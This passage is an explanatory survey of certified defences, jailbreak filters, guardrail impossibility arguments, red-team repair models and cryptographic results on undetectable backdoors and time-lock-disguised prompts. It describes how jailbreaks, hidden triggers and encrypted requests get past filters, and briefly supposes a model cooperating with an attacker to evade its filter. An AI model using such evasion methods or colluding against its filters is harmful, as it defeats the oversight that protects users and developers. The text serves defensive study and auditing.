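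The noisy copies form a cloud centred on $x$, and an attacker who adds $\delta$ to the input moves the whole cloud by $\delta$. The defender knows only that $f$ gives the top answer on a share $p$ of the original cloud. Cohen and colleagues prove that the worst $f$ consistent with this puts all its other answers beyond a flat boundary, perpendicular to $\delta$ and on the side the cloud moves towards. For a share $p$ of the cloud to lie on the near side, the boundary must be at distance $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$ from the centre. The top answer keeps its majority until the cloud's centre reaches the boundary, when half of the normal distribution lies on each side. No other $f$ with the same share $p$ can lose the majority sooner.

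With $\sigma=0.5$ and $p=0.9$, the inverse normal function gives 1.28, so the safe radius is 0.64. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an attacker within that radius could change a single value by 163 of its 255 brightness levels, or 1,000 values by about 5 levels each. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. An attacker who changed them all equally could change each by less than half a level, so the certificate would not cover an attack that changed every value by one level.

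Cohen and colleagues certified a classifier for ImageNet, where guessing would be right 0.1% of the time. At a radius of 0.5, certified accuracy was 49% and ordinary accuracy was 67%. These fell to 37% and 57% at a radius of 1, and to 12% and 44% at a radius of 3. Larger radii need more noise, which obscures more of the image.

#### Confidence instead of certainty

Nobody can calculate $p$ exactly for a large network, so the defender estimates it. Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies to guess the top answer and another 100,000 to find a lower limit on its probability. They set this limit so that it would exceed the true value at most 0.1% of the time, which means that on average at most one certificate in a thousand would be wrong. If 90,000 of the 100,000 copies gave the top answer, the lower limit would be about 0.897 and the certified radius 0.63 instead of 0.64. Even if every copy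 agreed, the radius could not exceed about $3.8\sigma$.

The defender controls the noise in these samples and uses them only to estimate $p$. The theorem then covers every change within the radius, however cleverly an attacker searches. The trials in a failed attack campaign, by contrast, provide little evidence about an attacker who searches.

In use, the smoothed classifier also takes its vote over a limited number of copies, and it declines to answer when the vote is too close. It declined on 12% of ordinary ImageNet pictures with 100 copies and on 1% with 10,000. An attacker can raise that rate by altering inputs so that the vote is nearly tied, even while staying within the certified radius. If a malware filter lets through apps on which it reaches no verdict, an attacker can get malware past it this way without causing it to classify the malware as safe.

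### Erase-and-check for text

Jailbreaks often consist of a forbidden request with extra text added, such as a string of characters that a program has optimised. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) presents a certificate against such additions. Its procedure, erase-and-check, requires a filter that classifies prompts as harmful or safe. It runs the filter on the submitted prompt, then on the prompt without its last token, without its last two, and so on up to a limit of $d$ tokens. If the filter flags any of these versions as harmful, the procedure blocks the prompt.

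To prove this, suppose $d$ is 20 and the attacker appends 15 tokens to a request. One of the shortened versions is then exactly the original request. If the filter recognises that request as harmful, the procedure blocks the attack, whatever the 15 tokens were. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about $10^{90}$ suffixes of 20 tokens, and guarding against all of them in this way takes 21 runs of the filter.

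Kumar and colleagues extended this to insertions elsewhere in the prompt by deleting every combination of tokens that the attacker might have added. The table shows how many versions the filter would have to check for a submitted prompt of 100 tokens.

| What the attacker may add | Versions to check |
|---|---|
| Up to 20 tokens at the end | 21 |
| One block of up to 20 tokens, anywhere | About 1,800 |
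| Two such blocks | Over a million |
| Up to 6 single tokens, scattered anywhere | About 1.3 billion |

With a small, fast filter, the procedure took 0.3 seconds per test prompt to cover one block of up to 30 tokens. Covering scattered tokens took 0.32 seconds for up to two tokens, 4.59 seconds for up to four and 28.11 seconds for up to six. Checking only a random 30% of the shortened versions was faster and still caught over 90% of suffixes from one known attack, but it provides no certificate.

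The procedure certifiably blocks at least the share of harmful requests that the filter recognises when nothing has been added to them. A filter built from Llama 2, an open language model, recognised 92% of the 520 AdvBench requests, and the small filter recognised all of 120 held-out requests. By the zero-failure bound, the small filter's true miss rate could still be as high as 2.5%, even for requests from the same source. In the suffix version, the Llama 2 filter let through at least 97% of harmless prompts and the small filter at least 98%. Checking more deletions raises the chance of a false alarm, and the Llama 2 filter's accuracy on harmless prompts fell faster when it had to check for insertions anywhere in the text.

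The certificate therefore depends on the filter recognising harmful requests. If an attacker rewrites a request in bureaucratic prose, no deletion restores the plain version, so the filter has to recognise the rewritten one. Such rewriting greatly raised the rate of harmful answers in tests by Galisai and colleagues. Majumdar and Chavan (2026) likewise describe the guarantee in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* as limited to certain token-level attacks of bounded size and dependent on the filter detecting the original request. A jailbreak that fills a long prompt with hundreds of examples would also exceed any practical $d$.

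### Newer certificates for language models

Several later methods apply smoothing to text. SmoothLLM makes many copies of a prompt, changes random characters in each, and combines the model's responses. Unlike the certificate Cohen and colleagues gave for images, SmoothLLM's relies on an assumption about attacks, namely that a jailbreak always fails once at least $k$ of its characters have changed. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) reports that this rarely holds, because success rates fall gradually as more characters change. It assumes instead that a jailbreak then fails with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$, and supports this with measurements on two known attack methods. This weaker assumption is more believable, but an unlisted attack could still survive many changed characters, and the certificate would not apply to it.

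Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, instead limit how many tokens the attacker changes. Their method deletes random parts of a prompt and relies on how consistent the results are over many deletions. A simplified example shows how counting can give a guarantee. Suppose each vote uses 10 tokens chosen at random from a prompt of 100, and the attacker changes 5 of the 100. The share of votes that include none of the changed tokens is

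$$\binom{95}{10}\Big/\binom{100}{10}\approx 0.58.$$

The attacker can therefore influence at most 42% of the votes, so an answer that had 95% of them keeps its majority. A model can hardly understand a request from a tenth of its words, so Cheng and colleagues trained theirs to cope with missing text. On Llama 3, the success rate of gradient-based attacks fell from 84.2% to 1.2%, and the model kept 94.1% of its usefulness on harmless tasks, compared with 74.3% for methods that change characters. The 1.2% was measured against known attacks, and only the limit on changed tokens covers unknown ones.

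Direct verification of language models has made little progress. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes an attempt to show that GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters, predicts the same next token when the numbers that represent the prompt change by up to 0.002. Replacing a word usually changes those numbers by far more. The method succeeded for 54% of 50 samples when it enlarged its error estimates by a factor of 1.5, but that factor allowed some false certificates. A factor of 2 eliminated them in all the tests but lowered the success rate to 40%. Choosing a factor because it removed the observed errors is sensible engineering, but the result is not a strict proof.

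VNN-COMP includes a more modest task with text. A language model turns each sentence into 30 numbers, and the verifier checks a small classifier over the smallest box that contains the numbers for a sentence's known rewordings. The proof covers every point in the box, including many that nobody has tested. But it doesn't limit where the language model places a new rewording, which may fall outside the box.

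### Correct proofs that do not stop an attack

A certificate gives a much stronger guarantee than adversarial training, but only for the set of inputs that its proof covers. Attackers have no reason to stay within that set, and new gadgets or a different kind of pixel change can defeat a certified component just as they defeated adversarially trained ones.

Each certificate also applies to only one original input. A certified accuracy of 66% means that 66% of the test images were classified correctly and certified, so an attacker who can choose the starting input can pick one from the other 34%, or one that nobody has tested.

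Even inside the set, a certificate shows only that an answer is stable. A detector that labels every app harmless never changes its answer, so it would get the largest possible radius for every piece of malware. Certified accuracy avoids this problem by counting only correct answers, but measuring it requires the correct labels. In use, the detector receives only the app that the attacker submits. If the attacker has changed the original app enough, the detector may label it harmless and certify that answer too, so a large radius is not evidence that an unfamiliar input is safe.

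Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that certified robustness does not yet amount to security, partly because users may expect too much from the word "guaranteed". The word appears in the title of *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026), a defence for any language model. Before relying on such a guarantee, a buyer should find out which changes it covers, what it assumes about the attack, and how much it impairs ordinary use.

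### Rounding errors and faulty verifiers

Most proofs treat a network as a function of exact numbers, but computers round. *TAO* (2025) notes that such a proof can certify a network that fails when a computer runs it. In 32-bit arithmetic, adding 1 to 100 million and then subtracting 100 million gives 0, while doing the subtraction first gives 1. The result of a long sum therefore depends on its order, which can vary with the hardware. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) describes a common neuron function that never decreases in exact arithmetic but sometimes does in 32-bit arithmetic.

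These differences are usually tiny and matter only when a score is very close to the boundary. Kaulen and colleagues found such cases in the 2025 competition, where the same counterexample could work on one machine and fail on another. The organisers therefore scored the results twice. Allowing a tolerance of one millionth raised one tool's count of wrong or unsupported answers from 55 to 437. In 2026 the organisers accepted near-miss counterexamples but no longer used them to penalise a tool that claimed a proof.

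A malicious supplier could make the differences large. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) describes a network that behaves properly in theory but reverses its predictions when it runs in a particular computing environment. Verifying the network at higher precision does not help unless the deployed network uses that precision too. This attack goes beyond evasion because the attacker must control how the network is built, but an auditor of a model from an outside supplier should take it seriously.

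Verifiers also have bugs. In the main track of the 2026 competition, Ladner and colleagues recorded 94 wrong answers or missing counterexamples for the tool in fourth place and one for the winner. Some test problems now contain hidden counterexamples that attacks rarely find, to catch verifiers that claim false proofs. In the longer term, the organisers want each tool to write out its proofs. A separate, much simpler program could then check them, so an auditor would no longer need to trust the verifier.

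### The value of a narrow proof

Defenders of certificates can reply that even a narrow proof permanently rules out a whole class of attacks. Cohen and colleagues present certificates as a way out of a "cat-and-mouse game" in which each new defence lasts until somebody finds a stronger attack. Kumar and colleagues note that 20-token suffixes had reduced GPT-3.5's refusal rate on harmful requests to as little as 16%. With erase-and-check in front of the model, no suffix of that length, however improved, would get a request past the filter if the filter recognises the request as harmful without the suffix. The developer could stop testing such suffixes and spend the effort elsewhere.

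A certificate that rules out optimised suffixes raises a component's work factor only if those suffixes were the attack that took the least effort. Ready-made templates usually took less effort in the tests by Ehghaghi and colleagues, and many templates add far more than 20 tokens. For a model with that weakness, the certificate would be correct but would hardly increase the attacker's work.

A proof is most useful when something prevents an attacker from supplying inputs outside the stated set. One long-standing VNN-COMP task concerns networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. These networks have only five inputs, which describe the positions and movements of the aircraft, and the claims cover whole ranges of these values instead of small changes around an example. Another task requires proofs about a controller over its entire permitted range. A developer can sometimes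 create similar conditions by placing a simple check in front of a component to reject inputs outside the range the proof covers. An attacker would then have to defeat the check, which is ordinary software and much easier to verify than a large network.

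## Fixed guardrails and continual repair

A formal certificate covers a stated set of inputs, but a chatbot has to accept almost any text. In *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025), Apostol Vassilev, a senior scientist at NIST, argues that no finite set of guardrails can hold against every possible prompt. He adapts Kurt Gödel's 1931 incompleteness theorem, which shows that no finite and consistent set of rules can prove every true statement of arithmetic. *IEEE Security & Privacy* published the paper in 2026. The proof has a gap, but a narrower result about perfect filters holds.

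### The proof

Vassilev uses a version of Gödel's theorem that Gregory Chaitin published in 1974, which concerns the length of computer programs. A very short program can print the letter "a" a million times, but a random string of a million letters usually has no program much shorter than the string itself. The proof is about the following statement, in which $x$ is a prompt and $n$ is a number:

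> Every program that outputs $x$ is longer than $n$ bits.

It has four steps:

1. There are infinitely many blocked prompts. If there were only finitely many, one of them would be the longest. An attacker could put a harmless question about the weather in front of it, followed by an instruction to ignore that question. The result would be a longer prompt with the same forbidden request, which is a contradiction.
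2. The statement is true of some blocked prompts. There are fewer than $2^{n+1}$ programs of $n$ bits or less, and each outputs at most one prompt, so they cannot output all of an infinite set.
3. Suppose that a checker could verify a proof of the statement for some blocked prompt, however large $n$ was. A search program could then go through all blocked prompts and all possible proofs in order of length, and output the first prompt for which the checker accepted a proof.
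4. That search program would be too short. The number $n$ appears in it only once and takes up about $\log_2 n$ bits. If the rest of the program took 10,000 bits and $n$ were a million, the whole program would have about 10,020 bits. Yet it would output a prompt that supposedly no program of a million bits or less can output. So no such proof exists.

These steps show that some true statements about blocked prompts have no proof the checker could accept. Vassilev concludes that "there are adversarial prompts that will evade any policy".

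### Why the conclusion does not follow

The unprovable statement is about the length of programs, and a filter can block a prompt without determining that length. Suppose a policy forbids every prompt that contains the word "bomb". There are infinitely many such prompts, and a filter can catch all of them by scanning each prompt once. These include prompts for which the checker can never prove that every program that outputs them is longer than a million bits.

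A filter that blocks everything is an even simpler counterexample. It blocks infinitely many prompts, and a program can list them, so all four steps of the proof apply to it. But no prompt gets past this filter, so those steps cannot prove that a successful jailbreak exists.

The problem is that the proof uses one set of prompts in two senses. Vassilev defines the set as the prompts that the policy classifies as unacceptable and blocks, so no prompt in it is a successful jailbreak. But the first step works only for the set of all harmful prompts, because a filter with a fixed list of banned prompts would let the lengthened version through. If the set contains all harmful prompts, including those the filter misses, the search program in the third step must be able to list them all. It could then eventually confirm that any given harmful prompt is harmful, so the proof would assume much of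 the ability that Vassilev wants to rule out.

Vassilev also argues less formally that language is too ambiguous for a finite set of rules. The request "Show me how people break encryption systems used by banks" could come from a historian, a student of cryptography or a thief. A filter that sees only this sentence has to treat all three alike, so it cannot correctly apply a policy that depends on their purpose. This limit is real and does not depend on Gödel's results, but a developer can still stop the thief's request by accepting that the historian's will be blocked too.

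One rule can cover any number of prompts, so the endless variety of language does not mean that a finite set of rules must leave a gap. Erase-and-check, for example, covers every short suffix added to a harmful request that its filter detects.

Published responses have mostly repeated Vassilev's claim or built on it. Help Net Security's *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt* reported it without criticism. Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, credits Vassilev as an inspiration and gives a cleaner proof with a similar gap. For large $n$, no fixed proof system can prove that a particular case, consisting of an input, an output and a policy, both complies with the policy and cannot be generated by a program of $n$ bits or fewer. Hasan concludes from this that the system cannot certify every complex case that complies.

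The difficulty may come entirely from the part about program length. If a policy only limits answers to 100 characters, a verifier can certify every compliant case by counting characters, however complex the input. Hasan recommends that systems attach a proof of compliance to each output. That may be useful in practice, but if a compliant case had no proof, the system could not attach one.

### What a sound version needs

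A correct impossibility result must require that harmless material gets through, since otherwise the developer can block everything. It also needs a policy that no algorithm can apply correctly in every case. Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) meet both requirements in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*. They study filters that check a model's outputs, and call a filter exact if it blocks every forbidden output and passes every permitted one. They prove that if the model can produce any finite text, an exact filter exists if and only if the policy is decidable, meaning that some algorithm can always determine in finite time whether the policy forbids a given text.

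If the policy is undecidable, every filter makes infinitely many mistakes. If a filter made only finitely many, a programmer could add a finite list of corrections and make it exact. A filter that lets no forbidden output through must therefore block infinitely many permitted ones.

Some policies are decidable, including any finite list of banned phrases, but policies about what computer code does are often undecidable. For any program $M$, one can write a new program that does nothing but run $M$ until $M$ stops, and then deletes the user's files. The new program is harmful exactly when $M$ stops. A filter that correctly judged all such programs could therefore tell whether any program stops, and Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no algorithm can do that.

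Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends this to every policy that judges programs only by the results they return, except those that forbid all programs or none. Amer and colleagues prove a version for the actions a program performs while it runs, because a program can do harm without ever finishing. They also identify a policy to which Gödel's theorem does apply. No filter can block every false statement of arithmetic and pass every true one. An algorithm can, however, judge all statements that involve addition but not multiplication.

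Filters can still be useful despite these results. Undecidability rules out a single procedure that works for all programs, as *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* (2026) also explains, but someone may be able to prove that a particular program is safe. A developer can also restrict the code that a model may produce. If every program must stop within a known number of steps, the filter can run each one in isolation and check what it does.

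The infinitely many mistakes may also be very rare in ordinary use. Amer and colleagues show that, for any fixed pattern of use, some filter blocks every forbidden output and wrongly blocks permitted ones as rarely as desired. The filter passes the permitted outputs in a finite set that contains nearly all the outputs people actually get, and blocks everything else. No general algorithm can build such filters for an undecidable policy, but because they exist, the theorem sets no minimum on the average error.

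A low average error gives little comfort if attackers choose the outputs. Suppose that attackers account for one use in 10,000, get a forbidden output past the filter half the time, and do at least $1 million of damage each time they succeed. The expected loss is then at least

$$0.0001 \times 0.5 \times \$1{,}000{,}000 = \$50$$

per use, however accurate the filter is for everyone else. This calculation holds for decidable policies too, so a developer cannot avoid the problem by choosing a policy that an algorithm could in principle apply.

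### Finite context windows

Real models accept prompts only up to a maximum length, called the context window. Vassilev gives a second theorem for this case, but its proof has an additional problem. If short programs can output every blocked prompt, the statement about program length is false for all of those prompts. Vassilev counts the theorem as satisfied here because a false statement has no proof. But the theorem holds only if there is a true statement without a proof, and this case does not provide one.

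A finite window removes the impossibility in principle, because a table listing the right answer for each of the finitely many possible prompts would be a perfect filter. Nobody could build that table by testing, because with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and a window of a million, the number of full-length prompts has about 4.5 million digits. But a filter can get the right answers without a table, as the filter for the word "bomb" does by applying one rule to all these prompts.

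Amer and colleagues make the same point about outputs of limited length. An exact filter exists for each limit, but if the policy is undecidable, no single algorithm can construct the filter for every limit. This does not show that the filter for any particular system would be hard to build or slow to run. Other researchers have shown, under cryptographic assumptions, that an efficient filter may not exist even where an exact one does.

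### NIST's advice

In June 2026, NIST presented Vassilev's result as a reason to abandon "one and done" security. It recommended that red teams, who attack a system to improve it, search constantly for new adversarial prompts, and that developers update the guardrails whenever the teams find one. It also recommended that organisations prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds.

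This is good advice even though the proof does not support it. The successful attacks on language models by Nasr and colleagues and by AISI's experts are better evidence for it, because the theorem would apply equally to a filter that blocks everything. Singh (2026) proves in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* that tests before certification cannot bound the harm from an attacker who acts only afterwards, which is another reason to keep watching a component after it passes an audit.

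### How many rounds of repair are enough

Majumdar and Chavan accept Vassilev's result for guardrails that never change and ask what developers can achieve by updating them. In their model, an attack is one specific input together with its context, such as the earlier conversation and the tools available. Testing proceeds in rounds, with repairs after each round, under three assumptions:

- In every round, testers have a chance of at least $\varepsilon$ of finding each attack that still works, whatever happened in earlier rounds.
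- The developer successfully repairs every attack that testers find before the next round.
- Later updates never undo an earlier repair.

If there are $N$ possible attacks, the probability that any of them still works after $t$ rounds is at most

$$N(1-\varepsilon)^t.$$

Each attack survives a round with probability at most $1-\varepsilon$, so it survives $t$ rounds with probability at most $(1-\varepsilon)^t$. The chance that at least one of the $N$ attacks survives is at most the sum of their separate chances. Neither the attacks nor the rounds need to be independent.

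To reduce the risk to $\delta$, it is enough to run

$$t \ge \frac{\ln(N/\delta)}{\varepsilon}$$

rounds. With a million attacks, a 1% chance of finding each one per round, and an acceptable risk of 5%, this comes to about 1,700 rounds. At one round a day, the work would take less than five years.

The 1% figure is very demanding. If all million attacks work at the start, the testers must find an average of 10,000 in the first round. If each round instead finds a single attack, chosen at random from the million, then $\varepsilon$ is one in a million and the formula gives about 17 million rounds, or some 46,000 years at one round per day.

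Repairs that stop whole families of attacks help more than a modest increase in testing. Majumdar and Chavan prove a version of the bound in which finding any member of a family lets the developer repair all of it. If the million attacks fall into 1,000 families of equal size and each round still finds one attack at random, about 9,900 rounds, or 27 years, are enough. Such repairs are harder to confirm, however, because blocking the prompt a tester found does not show that related prompts no longer work.

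### Attacks that testers cannot find

The assumption about discovery is the hardest to justify for an unlisted attacker. If none of the testers' methods can produce an attack, its chance of discovery is zero and the bound does not cover it. AutoPI, for instance, leaves out gradient-optimised strings, so testing with AutoPI alone would leave those attacks unrepaired after any number of rounds. The developer also cannot estimate $\varepsilon$ from the attacks already found, because those are attacks the testers were able to find.

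Combining several methods helps because one may find attacks that another misses. Majumdar and Chavan consider a company that divides its effort among automated tests, human red teams and reports of real incidents. Success depends on each attack's chance of discovery added up over all rounds, so the chance per round can fall over time, as long as it does not fall too fast.

For example, suppose that the chance of finding and repairing an attack is $1/t$ in each round $t$ from the second onwards. The attack survives to the end of round $n$ with probability $1/n$, so the developer will almost certainly repair it eventually. If the chance is $1/t^2$, testing falls off too quickly, and the attack has a 50% chance of surviving forever:

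$$\prod_{t=2}^{\infty}\left(1-\frac{1}{t^2}\right)=\frac12.$$

A company that owns a suitable testing tool but uses it less and less may therefore never find the attack. Reports of real incidents can reveal some of the attacks that testing misses, but they arrive after someone has been harmed, and the theorem covers only preventing further attacks.

### Repairs that fail or do not last

Failed repairs slow the process without stopping it, provided they do not damage earlier protection. If repairs work only half the time, the chance of removing an attack in each round halves, and the required number of rounds roughly doubles. The developer must also be able to tell whether a repair worked. Because a model's answers vary, an old attack that fails once when retested is weak evidence that it no longer works.

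Updates that undo earlier repairs do more damage to the guarantee. Suppose that testers find and repair each working attack with a 1% chance per round, but each update also has a one in 10,000 chance of reopening any given repaired attack. The numbers settle when as many attacks reopen as close:

$$0.01 \times \text{open} = 0.0001 \times \text{closed}.$$

About 1% of the attacks, or nearly 10,000 out of a million, would then be open at any time, no matter how many rounds the testers ran.

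Experiments give good reason to expect this problem. Ehghaghi and colleagues found that extra safety training made a small model more vulnerable to a gradient attack. Majumdar and Chavan cite other research in which further training disrupted a model's safety behaviour. They propose that developers keep a growing collection of past attacks and run all of them against every update. Nancy Wang, chief technology officer of the password company 1Password, similarly told Help Net Security that any change to a model or its instructions should automatically trigger a set of test attacks.

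The collection also needs harmless prompts. Without a requirement to accept legitimate requests, a developer could satisfy all three assumptions of the theorem by blocking everything after the first round. Majumdar and Chavan therefore require each new filter to block every stored attack and accept every stored harmless prompt. They built a demonstration in Lean, a language for computer-checkable proofs, on top of garak, an open-source tool for attacking language models. A check of this kind can show that an updated filter still blocks the stored attacks, but it does not cover variants that nobody has stored.

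### When new attacks keep becoming possible

A developer may also add new weaknesses while repairing old ones. A longer context window allows attacks that did not fit before, such as jailbreaks that fill a prompt with hundreds of examples, and a new tool gives attackers new actions to target. Majumdar and Chavan extend their model to a list of possible attacks that grows without end. If testers have at least a 1% chance per round of finding a particular attack once it becomes possible, the chance that it still works 300 rounds later is at most 5%. Under the same assumptions as before, the developer will eventually repair the weakness behind each attack on the list.

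Even if every attack is eventually repaired, there may never be a time when all attacks fail. If the developer repairs attacks $x_1, x_2, x_3, \ldots$ in order, one per round, then $x_{500}$ stops working permanently in round 500, but $x_{501}$ is still open. Some attack will always be open if each version of the defence covers only finitely many of them, and an attacker can switch to whichever one is open.

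The number of open attacks depends on how fast new ones appear. If ten become possible in every round, and testers find and repair each with a 1% chance per round, the total settles at

$$\frac{10}{0.01}=1{,}000$$

open attacks. Doubling the testers' chance of finding each one would halve that number but never bring it to zero. A repair that covers an infinite family can do better. A filter for a banned word needs no update when prompts get longer, so the permanent gap is a consequence of finite repairs and not of endless language alone.

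If Vassilev's theorem were correct for every filter, it would still apply after an update, because each updated version is a fixed filter until the next update. Majumdar and Chavan prove that if repairs last and eventually cover every attack in a finite set, some version of the defence covers them all at once. Claiming that every version misses an attack in that set would therefore be contradictory. They avoid the contradiction by allowing the missed attacks to lie outside the finite set, or the updates to produce a different kind of defence.

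### Making attacks unprofitable

NIST's stated goal is not to eliminate every attack but to make finding one cost more than attackers can afford. Majumdar and Chavan study a closely related condition, that the cost exceeds what the attacker expects to gain. In their model, a developer and an attacker race to find the same weakness. The developer finds it at a rate $m$, and the attacker at a rate $ra$, where $a$ is the attacker's effort and $r$ measures how productive that effort is. If the attacker wins, the attack works until the developer repairs it, which takes $1/\mu$ on average, and earns the attacker $v$ per unit of time. With a cost of $c$ per unit of effort, the attacker's expected profit is

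$$\frac{v}{\mu}\cdot\frac{ra}{ra+m}-ca.$$

The first small amount of effort is the most productive. It brings in $vr/(m\mu)$ per unit, so attacking does not pay at all if

$$m\mu \ge \frac{vr}{c}.$$

In one illustration, $v=4$ and the other quantities equal 1. The product $m\mu$ is 1, the threshold is 4, and an attacker who chooses the most profitable effort succeeds half the time. If the developer doubled the speeds of both discovery and repair, the attacker would give up. But if cheaper AI later halved the attacker's costs, the threshold would rise to 8, and both speeds would have to increase by another 41% to deter the attacker.

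These numbers are invented, and the model assumes that the attacker knows how much the developer has invested and cares only about profit. Majumdar and Chavan note that the developer may reasonably invest less than deterrence requires if deterrence costs more than the losses it would prevent.

The model also assumes that an attacker's gain depends on how long the attack works. That fits someone who sells access to a jailbreak, but someone who wants a single dangerous answer gains everything as soon as they get it. If that answer is worth $G$, attacking stops being worthwhile only when $m \ge Gr/c$. The speed of repair no longer appears in the condition, so the developer can deter this attacker only by finding the weakness sooner or by making the search more expensive.

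## What cryptography implies for filters and audits

A filter that applies a policy correctly may exist but be too slow for anyone to run. Cryptographers study this kind of gap between what exists and what someone with limited computing power can find or compute. In some of their results on machine learning, limited computing power hinders the auditor, the filter or the developer, which helps attackers, while in others it stops the attacker. Nearly all of these results assume, without proof, that some mathematical problem is hard to solve.

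### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Most audits assume that the developer wants the component to work. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) drops this assumption. In its example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model that approves or refuses loans. The company plants a backdoor, a hidden mechanism that lets anyone with a secret key change the model's answer by slightly altering an application, for instance in the last digits of the amount requested. The company could then sell these alterations to applicants. The bank's accuracy tests don't detect the backdoor, because such alterations almost never occur by chance.

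One version of the backdoor works for any classifier and uses a digital signature scheme, in which only the holder of a secret key can sign a message but anyone can check the signature. The company adds a signature check to the model, so that an input containing a valid signature gets whatever answer the company wants. Anyone without the key would have to forge a signature to find even one input on which the altered model differs from the original. An auditor with only black-box access therefore has no practical chance of finding the backdoor, though one who reads the code might notice the check.

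A white-box audit also fails for some simple models. Training usually starts from random numbers, and the company can follow the agreed algorithm on the agreed data but choose those numbers with a hidden pattern. Even an auditor who has the weights, the data and the numbers cannot detect the pattern without solving certain lattice problems, geometric problems that cryptographers believe to be hard. A similar backdoor for networks with one hidden layer relies on the difficulty of finding a group of fully connected points planted in a random graph. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether other popular training methods allow such backdoors.

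A white-box undetectable backdoor, if one were found, would also limit formal certificates. Suppose a training method always produces perfectly robust classifiers, and someone finds such a backdoor for it. An honest classifier then has no adversarial inputs, a backdoored one has an adversarial version of every input, and no efficient test can tell them apart. A sound verifier never certifies the backdoored classifier, because the claim would be false. If an efficient sound verifier often certified honest classifiers, it could be used to tell the two apart. So every efficient, sound verifier would have to fail to certify nearly all the honest classifiers, even though they are perfectly robust.

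Testing the finished model is therefore not enough for an auditor who suspects the supplier, who also needs evidence about how the model was trained. The supplier could provide a cryptographic proof that it ran the agreed algorithm, using random numbers from the client. *Backdoors in ML* (Alam and Saalmann, 2026), lecture notes from an MIT course, points out that such proofs are still inefficient for large models and cannot show that the supplier chose the training data honestly. The proofs also don't suit a client who hires the supplier for its expertise and has no algorithm to specify.

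### Filters with less time than the model they guard

Developers usually make filters much smaller and faster than the model behind them, because a filter has to check every prompt using little computation. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) shows how an attacker can exploit this difference by hiding a harmful request in a time-lock puzzle, which takes a known amount of time to solve. The filter runs out of time before solving the puzzle and lets the prompt through. The model then solves the puzzle and answers the request.

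The box is a time-lock puzzle, which cryptographers invented in the 1990s to send messages into the future. To open it, a computer squares a number $r$ over and over, $t$ times in all, keeping only the remainder after dividing by $n$. The sender made $n$ by multiplying two primes, $p$ and $q$, and can use them to take a shortcut:

$$r^{2^t} \bmod n = r^{e} \bmod n,\qquad e = 2^t \bmod (p-1)(q-1).$$

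With $p=7$, $q=11$, $r=2$ and $t=10$, ten squarings give 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and 16. The sender calculates that $2^{10}=1{,}024$ leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 60, and that $2^4=16$. If the primes have hundreds of digits and $t$ is in the billions, the sender still needs only a few thousand steps. Everyone else has to do billions of squarings in order, and extra computers don't help because each squaring starts from the result of the last. The proof assumes that nobody can find a faster way without knowing the primes.

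A filter could try to reject anything that looks like a locked box, but the proof also shows how to disguise the box as an ordinary prompt. Ordinary prompts vary at random, and a box that looks random can replace that variation.

The theorem shows that any language model that spends about $t$ steps on each token can be modified to answer locked requests while behaving identically to the original on almost all innocent prompts. No filter that takes far fewer than $t^{\varepsilon}$ steps, where $\varepsilon$ is a constant between 0 and 1, can tell locked requests from innocent prompts much better than guessing. Such a filter can stop the locked requests only by blocking innocent prompts too. Unlike Vassilev's theorem, this one therefore allows for a filter that blocks everything.

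The theorem is narrower than the claim in Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) that any safety system with fewer computational resources than the model will always have vulnerabilities. If $\varepsilon$ were one half and $t$ a trillion, the theorem would cover filters that take far fewer than a million steps, but not one with half the model's computing time. The modified model is also one that no honest developer would build, because it searches every prompt for a locked request and carries out whatever it finds.

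Ordinary models do something similar when they follow instructions to interpret disguised text. Quanta Magazine describes an experiment, inspired by the theory, in which Jaiden Fairoze and colleagues got several commercial chatbots to answer forbidden requests by disguising them in a form that the chatbots could decode but their filters could not. This is better evidence about real products than the theorem is, but it tested particular filters, which the developers could strengthen.

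The proof depends on the filter having less computing power than the model, so it does not apply when the filter has as much. However, if the model cooperates with the attacker, by sharing a secret key or publishing a key for encrypting requests, encrypted requests can get past even a filter with more computing power than the model.

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* also constructs a model whose harmful outputs look harmless to every efficient filter. A judge with unlimited time, which the paper compares to nature, decides what is harmful. The result could apply to the formula of a poison whose effects nobody can calculate. It has less bearing on written instructions, because a capable filter could in principle understand any instructions that a reader understands well enough to misuse.

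An auditor should therefore record how much computation the filter gets relative to the model. A filter that passed its tests may need new ones when the developer puts a stronger model behind it, even if the filter itself hasn't changed. The paper concludes that safety needs judgment inside the model as well as outside it. But the attacks by Nasr and colleagues also defeated models that developers had trained to resist them, so adding judgment inside the model does not guarantee safety.

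### When the attacker runs out of time

Garg and colleagues constructed a task in which limited computing power hinders the attacker. They added signatures to the inputs of an existing task, so that finding a damaging change requires forging a signature. Suppose a classifier gets 2% of ordinary inputs wrong, and an attacker with unlimited time can make it fail on 90% by changing each input slightly. Once the inputs carry signatures, the unlimited attacker still succeeds about 90% of the time, but an efficient attacker can do hardly better than 2%. This classifier is allowed to reject suspicious inputs. In a second task, it must always choose one of two labels. It still almost never fails against efficient attackers, but it fails about half the time against unlimited ones.

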